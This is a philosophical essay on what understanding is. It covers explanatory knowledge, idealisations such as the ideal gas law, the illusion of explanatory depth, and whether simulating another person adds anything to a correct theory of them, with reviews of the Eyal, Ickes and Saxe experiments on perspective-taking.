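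On this view, whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on who is using it. Christiaan Huygens, one of the best physicists of the seventeenth century, could not make sense of gravity acting across empty space, but physicists who grew up with Newton's theory worked with it easily. De Regt also requires that the explanation fit the observations and be free of contradiction, so understanding is not just a matter of fashion.

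Even so, someone can be skilled with a theory that is false. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and that air can absorb only so much of it. A chemist who knew this theory could predict at once that a candle under a glass jar would go out. He was right about the candle and grasped the theory well, but he did not understand burning. If he had burned a metal and weighed the ash, he would have found the ash heavier than the metal, which is hard to explain if burning releases a substance.

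### Is it only knowledge?

Kareem Khalifa, an American philosopher, thinks most of this is less novel than it looks. In his view, we understand why something happened when we know a correct explanation of it, and we understand it better when we know more of the explanation or have better scientific grounds for it. He agrees that this takes abilities but calls them "especially unspecial". Scientists who test an explanation have to rule out its rivals. The child who has ruled out colour as the reason the balloon rose already knows that a balloon of another colour would have risen too, and needs no further ability to know this. Emily Sullivan adds that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires an ability, because the driver must be able to notice if it is green instead.

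Khalifa has a plausible account of the schoolboy too. The boy's only evidence for the explanation is his textbook, and he has never compared it with an alternative, such as that Disraeli attacked out of ambition. He also knows very little of the full explanation. But suppose he tries to make up for this by memorising answers to the teacher's questions one by one. Each answer adds to his explanatory knowledge, but she can always think of a case he hasn't memorised, so he needs some way of producing answers himself. Khalifa could reply that nobody could know so much about a subject without being able to reason about it. That is probably true, but it makes the ability look more important than "unspecial" suggests.

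It may not be possible to settle whether this ability is part of understanding or only comes with knowing a good explanation well. On either view, someone who wants to find out whether the boy understands should give him questions he has not seen before.

A more important question is whether a person can come to understand something by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader with dyslexia whose history of the Comanche is full of errors, and who happens to misread every error as the truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader understands the subject, because his beliefs are accurate and fit together. Grimm, Khalifa and Duncan Pritchard find it implausible that anyone could understand something by such luck. Pritchard allows a milder kind. Suppose faulty wiring has burned down a man's house, and all his neighbours but one would tell him a convincing but false story about the cause. He happens to ask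 the one who tells the truth. According to Pritchard, the man understands why his house burned down but does not know why, because he could easily have asked someone else.

Kvanvig's reader would answer a historian's questions about the Comanche very well, but the historian would be unwise to trust what he says about the next book he reads. Similarly, an observer who assumes that everyone is like himself may be right about Abel's neighbour, but this would tell us little about how well he will judge a stranger.

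### Useful falsehoods

Catherine Elgin denies that an explanation has to be true to give understanding. One of her examples is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of it, T its absolute temperature and R a constant. The law describes a gas whose molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. There is no such gas, but students learn from the law why halving the volume of a real one doubles its pressure. Elgin compares it to a paint card in a hardware shop. The patch marked "jonquil yellow" may differ slightly from the actual shade, but it still shows a customer what the colour is like. She thinks that the ideal gas similarly displays a feature that real gases have.

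Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, gives a more conservative account of the same example. When physicists set the attraction between molecules to zero, they indicate that it makes no difference to the behaviour they want to explain. A student who reads the law this way learns something true about what the pressure depends on, without having to believe anything false.

The numbers support Strevens up to a point. Unlike the ideal gas law, van der Waals's equation allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a volume of 25 litres, both give a pressure of about 1 bar and differ by less than half a per cent. If we compress the gas into half a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and van der Waals's equation only about 40. Leaving out the attraction does no harm in the larger volume, where it is negligible,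 but it makes a considerable difference in the smaller one, and a student who ignores it there will misunderstand why the pressure is what it is. So an explanation can contain falsehoods, but it has to be true about the factors that make a difference to what it explains, and whoever uses it should know roughly which factors those are.

Angela Potochnik accepts less of this. She thinks the systems scientists study are so complicated that any usable account gets some causal patterns right and misrepresents the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she and Strevens may be trying to explain different things. Strevens wants to explain why the gas expanded at all, while Potochnik wants to explain everything this particular gas did in its container.

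The fully rational agent is also an idealisation. A historian explaining why Louis XIV relaxed his pressure on Holland in 1688 may treat him as fully rational. This is harmless if Louis would have made the same decision without his annoyance at James II. But if the annoyance changed his decision, the historian has left out something that made a difference, much like a chemist who uses the ideal gas law at 50 bar.

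### The feeling of understanding

People often feel that something suddenly makes sense. Hempel left this feeling out of his theory of explanation because, like familiarity, it can accompany bad answers. If an explanation were good whenever it satisfied its audience, a conspiracy theory would be a good explanation for those who believe it.

Michael Friedman objected in 1974 that a state can be psychological without being merely subjective. Knowledge involves belief, which is psychological, yet few people conclude that what we know is up to us. This is a good defence of understanding as an ability, but not as a feeling. De Regt later argued that a scientist can have the feeling of understanding without understanding, and vice versa.

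Thirst is fairly good evidence that a person needs water, but the philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the feeling of understanding is not useful evidence in the same way. He traced the feeling largely to overconfidence and hindsight, two biases that psychologists had already documented. Hindsight is the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. It could explain why we so easily make sense of Zilsel's bombed town, whether the people held out or gave way.

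Trout's argument gives us reason not to rely on the feeling of understanding alone. The feeling's value depends on how often people who have it can do what they think they can. Psychologists have measured something close to this.

### Zippers and can openers

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Next they tried to answer a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could answer, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

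Rozenblit and Keil found that participants rated their understanding of mechanisms higher before trying to explain them than afterwards. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the illusion.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Some participants' first ratings may therefore have accurately measured how well they could use the thing, although the examples on the scale should have made this less common. People also seem to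 count other people's knowledge as their own. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* reports four experiments in which participants claimed to understand an unfamiliar natural phenomenon better if they heard that scientists understood it, even though nobody had told them the explanation. The effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping the explanation secret.

Education does not reliably stop people from overestimating their own understanding. According to *The Curse of Expertise*, educated people accurately judged their grasp of topics that were merely familiar, but overrated their ability to explain topics related to what they had studied at college. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists are subject to this illusion in their own work.

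Other researchers have replicated the basic effect. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, examined it in two studies, each with 48 children from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, and had adults rate the children's explanations. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in all. They expected people who felt powerful to be more prone to it, but power had only a small effect.

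At least part of the fall in the ratings must be a general loss of confidence, although it is usually interpreted as people discovering gaps in what they know about the thing they tried to explain. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 participants. In the first, people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one and then rated all six again. In all three experiments, people who had tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings for things they had not explained. After struggling to explain a zipper, for example, they thought they knew less about how snow forms.

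Some of the drop in ratings may not come from explaining, because people tend to give lower ratings the second time they are asked. Meyers and colleagues included a comparison group in the second and third experiments who explained nothing. The groups were unequal in size, which suggests that more people dropped out of one than the other. If less reflective participants quit when they had to write an explanation, the results from those who stayed might exaggerate the effect. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effect was smaller in the third experiment, even though selective dropout was greater there.

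A lower second rating also does not prove that the first was too high, since people might become too modest after an embarrassing attempt. Their written explanations and their answers to the question about the mechanism are better evidence. Independent evidence also suggests that most people know few mechanisms. According to Grimm, in *Varieties of Understanding*, Keil cites studies in which people steadily lost most of what they had learned about mechanisms, such as the chemical cycle by which cells release energy. But Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, argues that people have rough frameworks of expectations and can judge when to rely on someone else's expertise. The cook with the onions gets by this way, and he is deluded only if he thinks he could explain the chemistry.

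We can learn little from these experiments about how well people judge their understanding of one another. Participants judged their knowledge of film plots fairly accurately, but someone can retell a plot correctly and be wrong about why the hero left his wife. Abel's observer may or may not overrate his understanding of the neighbour as badly as his understanding of zippers.

### Four tests

A better way to check someone's claim to understand is to give him questions whose answers he could not have memorised, and compare what he says with what happens. Grimm, Hills, de Regt and Khalifa would disagree about why his answers matter, but on each of their accounts someone who understands a thing well should be able to pass most of these tests:

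- New cases: he can apply the explanation to something he has not met before, as the child does when she infers that a hydrogen balloon will rise.
- Changed conditions: he can predict what the same thing or person will do in different circumstances, such as what Abel's neighbour will do on a cold day when there is no wood left to chop.
- Interventions: he can say what would follow if someone changed one factor and left the others alone, and which changes would make no difference. Filling the balloon with air would keep it on the ground, but painting it another colour would not.
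- Known limits: he can say where the explanation stops being reliable, like a chemist who uses the ideal gas law for carbon dioxide at 1 bar but not at 50.

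## What does simulation give that a correct theory of the agent leaves out?

Suppose an observer could pass every one of these tests on Abel's neighbour without ever having imagined anything from his point of view. She has a complete theory of him. For any situation, she can calculate what he will do, think and say, or how likely each possibility is, and what would follow if someone changed one of his beliefs or warmed his room. Her theory also covers his reasons, so she knows that he chopped wood because he was cold and not because he was stuck on a sentence. She works all this out the way an astronomer works out the position of a planet.

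Nobody has such a theory of anyone, and perhaps nobody could. The example is still useful because this observer knows everything a theory could tell her, whereas we usually simulate other people when we know too little about them to do anything else. If she still fails to understand something about the neighbour, simulation must do more than make up for missing information. Hempel would have said she lacks nothing, but philosophers who disagree have named several things she might lack. Some of these would be evidence about why the neighbour acted, some would be part of the explanation, and some would be worth having even though they explain nothing.

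### Which thoughts bear on the decision

Abel's neighbour believes thousands of things, and almost any of them could affect whether he goes to the woodpile. His belief that his axe belongs to his brother makes no difference unless he also believes that his brother is coming to fetch it at noon, and even then it makes none if he expects his brother to be late. Just twenty such beliefs, each of which he may or may not hold, can combine in more than a million (2²⁰) ways, and a rule about what cold people do would have to be correct for each combination.

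Nobody has managed to state in general terms which of a person's many beliefs are relevant to a given decision. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Yet people pick out what is relevant all day without much trouble, and Heal and Stueber conclude that we use this same ability on another person's behalf to find out which of his thoughts matter. An observer thinks about his cold room, the empty basket and the borrowed axe, and sees, without searching through a list, that he had better chop the wood before noon.

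Stueber uses the argument against Hempel's claim that empathy can only suggest hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on empathy, he thinks the belief about the axe can be the neighbour's reason for hurrying only if it counts in favour of hurrying, given the neighbour's other relevant beliefs and desires. He also thinks we can recognise this only by thinking it through as the neighbour did. If he is right, re-enactment helps us justify the explanation as well as discover it.

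This is a good account of how ordinary observers have to work, but it does not show that the observer with the complete theory is missing anything. She already has the answer for each of the million combinations, including which beliefs the neighbour took into account. Because of the frame problem, human beings need simulation in practice, or some other ability that they cannot put into rules. It does not follow that they learn anything from simulation that no theory could contain.

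Thinking a matter through can also give two answers, as it did for Zilsel's bombed town. In *Empathic Understanding*, the introduction to a collection of essays, Petraschka and Werner report that opponents of simulation use this as an objection. If an observer can imagine an exam candidate feeling either afraid or confident, the opponents argue, she needs a psychological theory to choose, so simulation threatens to collapse into theory-theory. That goes rather too far, because she might only need to know that the candidate failed last year. This is a fact about one person, not a generalisation about candidates, and she could still work out its effect by imagining it. But because she needs such facts, simulation gives her evidence that is only as good as her knowledge of the candidate.

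Stueber could reply that the observer with the theory knows which beliefs were the neighbour's reasons but does not see what made them reasons. This is a different objection, and it would hold even if someone solved the frame problem.

### Seeing the point

In a 2016 paper on how understanding people differs from understanding nature, Grimm describes a man who devotes himself to collecting saucers of mud, an example that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. An observer might know that the man wants the mud, where he expects to find the best of it, and how the hobby fits with his other beliefs and desires. She could predict which riverbank he will visit next. Grimm thinks she would still fail to understand him, because she cannot see what is good about a saucer of mud.

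Someone with a correct theory of the agent already grasps how things depend on one another, which is the kind of understanding Grimm describes in his work on balloons and other natural phenomena. To understand a person, he argues, we must also take the person's goal to be good, or at least worth choosing. This requirement counts against simulation as much as against theory. Someone who imagines being devoted to mud will make the same decisions as a man who collects saucers of it, and may still, in Grimm's words, "feel perplexed by the whole project." But if we learn that the mud in each saucer comes from a stretch of river where the collector used to fish with his father, most of us see the point at once, since we keep photographs for much the same reason.

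Morales-Carbonell (2021), in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, doubts that seeing the point requires anything beyond a grasp of dependence. He takes Grimm's "desirable" to mean that I could desire the thing myself, since somebody could desire almost anything. But I find out what I could desire in the same ways I find out what Sven could desire. I can consider what Sven has eaten before, or the tastes of his sister Sara, who resembles him and likes chocolate, or I can imagine him eating some. Each time I am working out how a desire depends on someone's history and surroundings. The collector's case seems to fit this account. The mud attracted him because of its connection with his father, and a complete theory of the collector would include that connection.

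Morales-Carbonell allows one exception. When we imagine ourselves in another person's position, we may actually want what he wants. The desire is real, but we do not act on it because we do not really believe we are in his position. We do not reason our way into such a desire, so it is not a grasp of dependence. Morales-Carbonell thinks it is valuable, but he is not convinced that we need it to understand other people.

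However, someone can desire a thing without seeing anything good in it. People who are short of iron sometimes crave chalk. If a doctor correctly tells a patient that she will soon have this craving, the patient knows that she can desire chalk. When the craving comes, she may still be as baffled by it as everyone else. So Grimm seems right that seeing the point of a desire takes a further step beyond finding it possible. The step need not be mysterious, since recognising the mud as a keepsake was enough.

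Evil aims are a more serious difficulty for Grimm. If a historian can understand the men who carried out a massacre only by taking their goal to be good, she must either share their view of it or admit that she does not understand them. Dishaw (2024) raises the same problem in *Being Understood* about political opponents, whom we might hope to understand without agreeing with them. He adds the case of a young scholar who has concluded that they ought to spend June with their family but cannot stop thinking about the work they could do instead. In May they still have not decided. The scholar does not believe that the work is a good reason to hesitate, so it would be odd if others had to believe it in order to understand them.

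Dishaw proposes a weaker requirement, on which understanding someone's decision means seeing the considerations that moved them as justifying it, whether or not we think they really do. For example, an older mentor may no longer think professional success matters so much, but remember when it seemed to matter more than anything. The mentor can still see the scholar's work as a reason to hesitate without believing it is a good one, much as we see a stick in water as bent while knowing it is straight.

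Some people's aims are hard to see even in this way. The encyclopedia's article on empathy mentions school shooters. Even with their manifestos, we cannot fully grasp how their motives could be reasons for what they did. We can only point out that isolated or depressed people sometimes behave like this. Part of the motive may be familiar, such as a wish for revenge or attention, but most of us cannot see how a wish for attention could count in favour of killing strangers. *Empathy and virtue* (Sofroni, 2025) considers whether people become less able to empathise with their less virtuous neighbours as they themselves become more virtuous, using the much milder example of a man called George who is afraid of mice.

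An observer does not seem to need to feel the attraction of a goal to explain an action. If she did, it would follow from Sofroni's suggestion that a saint could not explain a crime as well as a criminal could, which is hard to believe because the crime has the same causes whoever investigates it. An explanation should include what the agent saw in his goal. The collector went to the river because the mud reminded him of his father, and a theory that omitted this would be incomplete. But the observer can know how he saw the mud without seeing it that way herself. Sharing his response may have real benefits, though they do not explain why he went to the river. Grimm hopes that people who can see why others choose as they do will become more tolerant and more humble about their own views, and that historians may learn something about how to live.

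### Wanting someone to understand

Unlike planets, people often care a great deal whether others understand them. Dishaw's main example is Ava, who has decided to leave her job after twenty years. She tells her spouse, Mia, that the work has become dull and that she fears she is making no difference in the world. Mia replies, "Noted." She believes everything Ava tells her but does not try to see the decision from Ava's side. Ava could reasonably feel let down, even though Mia has no false beliefs about her reasons.

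In another version of the story, Mia says Ava is having a mid-life crisis. Mia knows the research on how life satisfaction varies with age, and she can say quite accurately whether Ava would still have resigned if she had been in the job for ten years instead of twenty, or if she had been single. Dishaw accepts that this Mia understands why Ava decided to leave. But Ava did not consider her age when she made the decision, so she will not recognise herself in the explanation.

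Neither version of Mia quite has the complete theory. In the first, she knows Ava's reasons only because Ava has listed them, and in the second, she can answer questions about other circumstances but ignores the reasons. To isolate what simulation adds, we have to suppose that Mia has worked out for herself exactly what moved Ava and how much each consideration mattered to her, but does not see why a dull job should be a reason to leave. Ava would probably still feel alone with her decision.

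*Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (Bailey 2022) describes something close to what Ava is missing, though it concerns emotions rather than decisions. Bailey defines "humane understanding" as the direct apprehension that another person's emotion is intelligible. Suppose a woman is furious because a colleague talked over her in a meeting. A friend could expect her anger just from knowing that interrupted people often get angry. If the friend imagines the meeting from her perspective, they notice how rude the colleague was, and her anger makes sense as a response to that rudeness. Bailey argues that we can get this understanding only through empathy, by which she means an emotionally charged way of imagining another person's perspective. She also argues that people have a deep need to be understood this way, and that because empathising itself meets this need, it is a way of caring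 and not just something that may lead us to help.

Bailey describes humane understanding as an epistemic good, but a critic could ask what the second friend has come to know. The woman may value the friend's response, but that does not show that the friend has learned anything. Perhaps the friend has learned that the anger was fitting. A purely predictive theory would leave this out, because it covers when people get angry and not when they should. But someone could reach the same conclusion without imagining the meeting, by asking how colleagues ought to treat one another. Bailey's claim that empathy is the only source of humane understanding therefore depends heavily on the word "direct", meaning that the friend who imagines the meeting sees that the anger makes sense without having to infer it from how colleagues should behave.

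It is not obvious why this difference should matter to the person who is angry, or to Ava. Dishaw answers that when Mia merely believes her, Ava gets back only her own beliefs, which is little better than being alone. When another person understands us, that person's own thoughts contain an accurate picture of us, and Dishaw calls this a way of being with someone. This explains what goes wrong when Mia says "Noted," but not what goes wrong when she has the complete theory. Her thoughts about Ava are then both accurate and her own, so having such thoughts can't be enough to keep someone company.

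Dishaw also requires Mia to see Ava's reasons as justifying the decision, so he can say that Mia does not yet understand Ava in his sense. But that does not explain why Ava should care about this extra requirement. Perhaps she wants to know that her reasons could move someone else. If Mia imagines twenty years of the same dull work and finds that she wants to leave too, Ava has some assurance that she is not merely being odd. Even an accurate calculation would not give Ava that assurance, because Mia could calculate the behaviour of someone whose reasons did not move her at all.

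Not everyone wants this kind of attention. If Abel's neighbour lit his fire to burn some letters, he probably wouldn't want anyone to imagine his morning in detail. Feeling understood isn't enough either, since a sympathetic friend may have imagined the wrong thing. Dishaw insists that we understand people only if we get them right, so even this benefit depends on good evidence about them. When Mia does get Ava right, what Ava gains from her sympathy is valuable in itself, but it doesn't improve the explanation of why Ava resigned, which Mia could have given just as well without it.

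### Mary and the cold morning

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a neuroscientist who has grown up in a black-and-white room. In the best-known version of the story, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they look at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time. She seems to learn what it is like to see red. If so, her complete physical theory left this out.

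The observer with a theory of Abel's neighbour could be in Mary's position. If she has always lived in a warm country, she may be able to predict everything he does when the temperature falls without knowing how it feels to be cold. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, say that Mary gains new abilities, such as being able to imagine red, rather than learning a new fact. On either view, the observer lacks something until she has felt cold herself.

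While Mary is still in her room, she cannot learn what red looks like by imagining that she is someone looking at a tomato. She has to see the colour herself. Once she has, she can infer that other people see the same colour when they look at tomatoes, without imagining herself in their place. Likewise, if the observer has ever been cold, she can infer that the neighbour feels roughly as she felt last January. So someone can know what another person's experience is like without having simulated that person.

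Simulation may be more useful for experiences that have many parts. Christiana Werner distinguishes simple experiences, such as seeing red, from complex ones made up of several simpler ones. If we have had each of the simpler experiences, we may be able to combine them in imagination, provided we follow a description from someone who has had the complex one. For example, a person who has been cold, frightened and bored at different times could listen to a soldier describe being all three at once and try to imagine it. The observer with the complete theory would know that the soldier felt all three, but she might have little idea what it was like until she tried to combine them in imagination.

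It is less clear that knowing what an experience is like helps to explain what someone did. Petraschka and Werner do not find it obvious that someone who knows how a state feels can better explain why a person acted than someone who knows only that the person was in that state. Collingwood, who left bare sensations out of re-enactment, would have agreed. He wrote that we "shall never know how the flowers smelt in the garden of Epicurus," and he did not regard this as a gap in history.

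In his chapter of Petraschka and Werner's *Empathy's Role in Understanding Persons, Literature, and Art* (2024), Stueber discusses the opposite view, held by two of his critics, Boisserie-Lacroix and Inchingolo. They argue that to explain an action we have to understand how strongly the agent's reasons moved him as well as what they were, and that this requires knowing how he felt. The argument has some merit. Someone who has never been cold could easily think a chill is a minor inconvenience, and be surprised that the neighbour interrupted his chapter because of it.

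The observer with the complete theory would not make that mistake. She knows that the neighbour stays at his desk when the room is at 14 degrees and goes out for wood at 12, and that he would put up with 12 if he had to finish the chapter that evening. There seems to be nothing more to know about how strongly the cold moved him. Everyone else can estimate such things by remembering how it feels to be cold, so the memory serves as evidence. According to the summary in *Empathic Understanding*, Stueber concludes that purely experiential empathy has no explanatory value of its own, but has practical value because it lets us give other people emotional support.

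He may be slightly too strict. The neighbour wanted to get warm because being cold is unpleasant, and this surely belongs in the explanation. An observer who had never felt anything unpleasant could use the word correctly and predict what the neighbour would do about the cold, but she would hardly know what she was attributing to him. To that extent, knowing what an experience is like contributes to the explanation. But she would not need to have felt this particular chill, since she could learn what "unpleasant" means from a headache or a wet sock. If she had never felt anything of that kind, she could not learn it by imagining herself at the neighbour's desk.

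## How accurate are people when they simulate others?

Nobody has a complete theory of another person, so in practice people imagine, guess or ask. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described various tests of how well people read others to 336 online workers. About 68 per cent expected participants told to imagine the other person's perspective to score higher than participants given no such instruction. The researchers had also thought this likely, but they then ran 25 experiments and did not find the benefit.

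### Twenty-five experiments

In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers in pictures or short videos. Depending on the test, they named the emotion in a face or posture, chose a word for the look in a pair of eyes, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone was lying. One group read an instruction to imagine being the person they saw, and a control group received no advice.

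Over all fifteen experiments, the group that imagined did slightly worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = −0.26). In one experiment with a gap of this size, the control group identified an average of 19.8 of 24 faces and the imagining group 19.1. Results varied a lot between experiments. In one test of smiles, the imagining group got 12.2 of 20 right and the controls 13.7, but when the researchers repeated the test, the imagining group did better, with 14.1 against 12.4. Of sixteen comparisons, three were significantly worse for the imagining group and one was significantly better. We can more safely conclude that the instruction doesn't help than that it does harm. In the test of lying, both groups got just under five out of ten, about what they would have got by guessing.

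Participants followed the instruction. They reported trying harder to take the other person's perspective, and they took longer (102 seconds instead of 79 for the faces in the first experiment). They also became a little less self-centred, as Eyal and colleagues showed with an adult version of the story about Maxi's chocolate. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play, and her sister moves it to a red one. In one experiment, adults without instructions estimated a 39 per cent chance that Vicki would look in the red container first, although she could not know the violin was there. Those who imagined being Vicki estimated 28 per cent.

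So the instruction helps observers with one step of simulation, which is setting aside what only they know. But they then have to replace it with something, and these participants' replacements were no more accurate.

A photograph of a stranger may give people too little information to imagine that person's perspective, so Eyal and colleagues ran nine experiments with couples, or with strangers who had just had a short conversation. Most participants predicted how their partner would rate things such as activities, films, jokes or opinions. Those told to imagine being their partner gave answers that were slightly further from the truth on average than the control group's, and they got no more answers exactly right. Here too, results varied from one experiment to the next. In one experiment with couples, the imagining group got 6.0 of 21 opinions exactly right and the control group 4.9. With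 other couples and the same opinions, the figures were 4.0 and 4.6.

Couples may fail to benefit from taking each other's perspective because they are so alike. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which husbands and wives would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that the other agreed with them. A spouse who sets aside their own opinions therefore loses good evidence about their partner's. This supports Gordon's principle of least pretending, at least among people who chose each other, but it doesn't support assuming that a stranger is like oneself.

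These experiments don't show how accurate people would be without simulating at all. People in the control groups also had to work out what somebody thought or felt, and many may have imagined the other person's position without being told to. The results therefore show only that urging people to simulate more doesn't make them more accurate.

Perhaps participants also imagined in the wrong way. The psychologist Daniel Batson distinguishes imagining oneself in another person's situation from imagining what that person, who may react differently, thinks and feels. *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress* reports studies of people caring for relatives or friends with cancer. Carers who imagined the patient's own experience tended to rate the symptoms more as the patient did than carers who imagined being ill themselves. This fits Gordon's view that simulating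 someone takes more than imagining oneself in their situation. But according to the same article, the studies measured accuracy poorly. In two of their experiments with couples, Eyal and colleagues also asked some participants to concentrate on what their partner thought or had said and done in the past, but this did not reliably improve their predictions either.

### Asking the other person

For their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Random guessing would get about three exactly right. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements,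 then made their predictions in another room.

| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number the predictor thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all of them | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The gap between 4.9 and 4.0 could easily be chance. However, the imagining group's answers also differed more from the partner's on average (1.7 points on the scale, compared with 1.5), and this difference was statistically significant. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half.

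As expected, people do better after hearing the answers, even if they hear them in words and not as numbers. But the groups did not differ reliably when asked to rate their confidence directly, and those who had asked their partners hardly noticed their advantage. On average, predictors thought they had 13.7 answers right when they had 6.2. Across the 25 experiments, imagining did not reliably make people more confident either. It made them less confident with strangers in pictures and made no clear difference with partners. Trout's warning about the feeling of understanding therefore applies to understanding people as well as zippers, because these predictors were about equally confident whether or not they had good evidence.

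Asking people works well for learning their opinions, which they can usually report, but less well for learning their reasons. Eyal and colleagues accept that people are sometimes wrong when they explain their own mental processes, and Weber said the same of motives. Abel's neighbour can probably say whether he dislikes the cold, but he may be wrong about why he went to the woodpile.

### Guessing a partner's thoughts

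The psychologist William Ickes measured whether people can tell what someone is thinking at a given moment, which is closer to what simulation theorists have in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*, he defines empathy as the ability to infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings, without specifying how people do this.

In his method, a camera records two people while they talk. As Judith Hall describes the procedure, each of them then watches the tape alone, stopping it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling and writing it down. Next they go through the tape again, stopping where the partner did, and guess what the partner wrote. Independent judges give each guess two points if it has essentially the same content as the partner's note, one if it is similar and none if it is different. If the partner wrote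 down ten thoughts and a guesser earns four of the twenty possible points, the score is 20 per cent.

Ickes has put the average score at about 20 per cent for strangers and somewhat over 30 per cent for close friends and married couples. These scores are low, but the test is hard. Participants have no list of possible thoughts to choose from, and a person may be thinking about his parking meter while he talks about his holiday. The scores also depend on the partner's memory and honesty.

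Friends may do better because they imagine each other more vividly, or because they know more about each other. If a woman goes quiet when the conversation turns to hospitals, a friend who knows her sister is having an operation on Friday can guess what she is thinking without much imagination. Ickes's scores do not separate the two explanations. But the couples who asked each other questions became more accurate and those who only imagined did not, which suggests that much of friends' advantage comes from what they know.

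### Projection

Being close to someone can also make people worse at taking that person's perspective. *Taking perspective the next time around* describes an experiment by Kenneth Savitsky and colleagues in which a speaker told a listener which objects to pick up. The listener could see a computer mouse and a toy mouse, but knew that the speaker could see only the computer mouse. When the speaker said to pick up the mouse, listeners looked at the toy more often if the speaker was a friend than if the speaker was a stranger. They apparently forgot more easily that a friend could not see the toy.

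People also project their wishes and bodily states onto others. Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues gave some people a coffee mug and asked others what they would pay for one. Owners usually want more for such a mug than buyers will offer. The owners overestimated what buyers would pay, and the buyers underestimated what owners would demand. Each group could easily have imagined being in the other's position, but they failed to imagine how much owning the mug changes its apparent value.

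In another study, Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym about hikers lost in the woods without food or water. People who had just exercised, and so were thirsty themselves, were more likely than people about to exercise to say that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. Both groups imagined the same situation, so their own thirst should not have affected their answers. We can't tell which group was right, because the hikers were imaginary.

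We would expect errors like these from people who use their own minds as a model. Goldman required the simulator to start from the same mental states as the other person, and the thirsty gym-goers did not. He described simulators as quarantining their own beliefs and desires, but projection shows that some of these still affect the result. An observer who has just come in from the snow will probably overestimate how much the cold bothers his neighbour, and imagining the neighbour's room in more detail may not correct the error.

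### The argument from error

Other mistakes are harder to explain as projection, and theory-theorists have used them to argue against simulation. Stich and Nichols held in *Second Thoughts on Simulation* that theory and off-line simulation were the only plausible accounts of how people predict behaviour, so an argument against one supports the other. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, credits them as the first to use people's errors in this way and states the argument most clearly.

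She begins with a physical example. An inner tube slides down a spiral waterslide that ends a foot above the pool. When asked where it will land, many people draw a path that keeps curving after the tube leaves the slide. People who tried it with a small model might also mark the wrong spot, but their errors would fall evenly on both sides of the right answer. The people who draw curves err in one direction because they believe that an object moving in a circle tends to keep doing so, and a consistent error like this suggests a false theory.

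Saxe finds the same sort of error in judgements about minds. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult see a dish of red and green beads and a dish of yellow ones. Someone moves a bead from the first dish into a bag under cover, and only the child knows that it is green. The child is then asked what colour the adult thinks it is. A child who projected her own knowledge would say green, and a child who simulated the adult successfully would say that he doesn't know. Most of the children said red, and none said yellow. Saxe thinks they were applying a false generalisation that someone who doesn't know something gets it wrong.

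She took an adult example from a study of married couples. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage. On the whole, they claimed as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good. Yet each predicted that the other would claim more of the credit and less of the blame. Students who had never met the couples expected this bias to be even stronger. If the spouses had used themselves as models, they would have predicted answers as fair as their own. They seem instead to have relied on a popular belief about human vanity, much like one of Abel's untested maxims.

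According to Saxe, simulation theorists most often reply that observers fed the wrong inputs into a sound simulation. She accepts this reply for people who attribute their own knowledge to others, such as the adults who expected Vicki to look in the red container. But she argues that it doesn't explain the errors in the bead or marriage studies unless simulation theorists can also explain why the inputs were wrong in that particular way.

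Simulation theory can perhaps explain the children's answers about the beads. A child who tries to set aside her knowledge that the bead is green might rule out green as a possible colour instead of just forgetting that it was the right one. Red is then the only colour left in the dish, and she doesn't consider yellow. This is only a guess, but it predicts the same answers as Saxe's generalisation. One could test it by adding blue beads to the dish and asking the children whether the adult knows the colour before asking what he thinks it is. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* claims more broadly that simulation can account for systematic errors, both when children make mistakes about false beliefs and when adults expect others to be more rational or selfish than they are.

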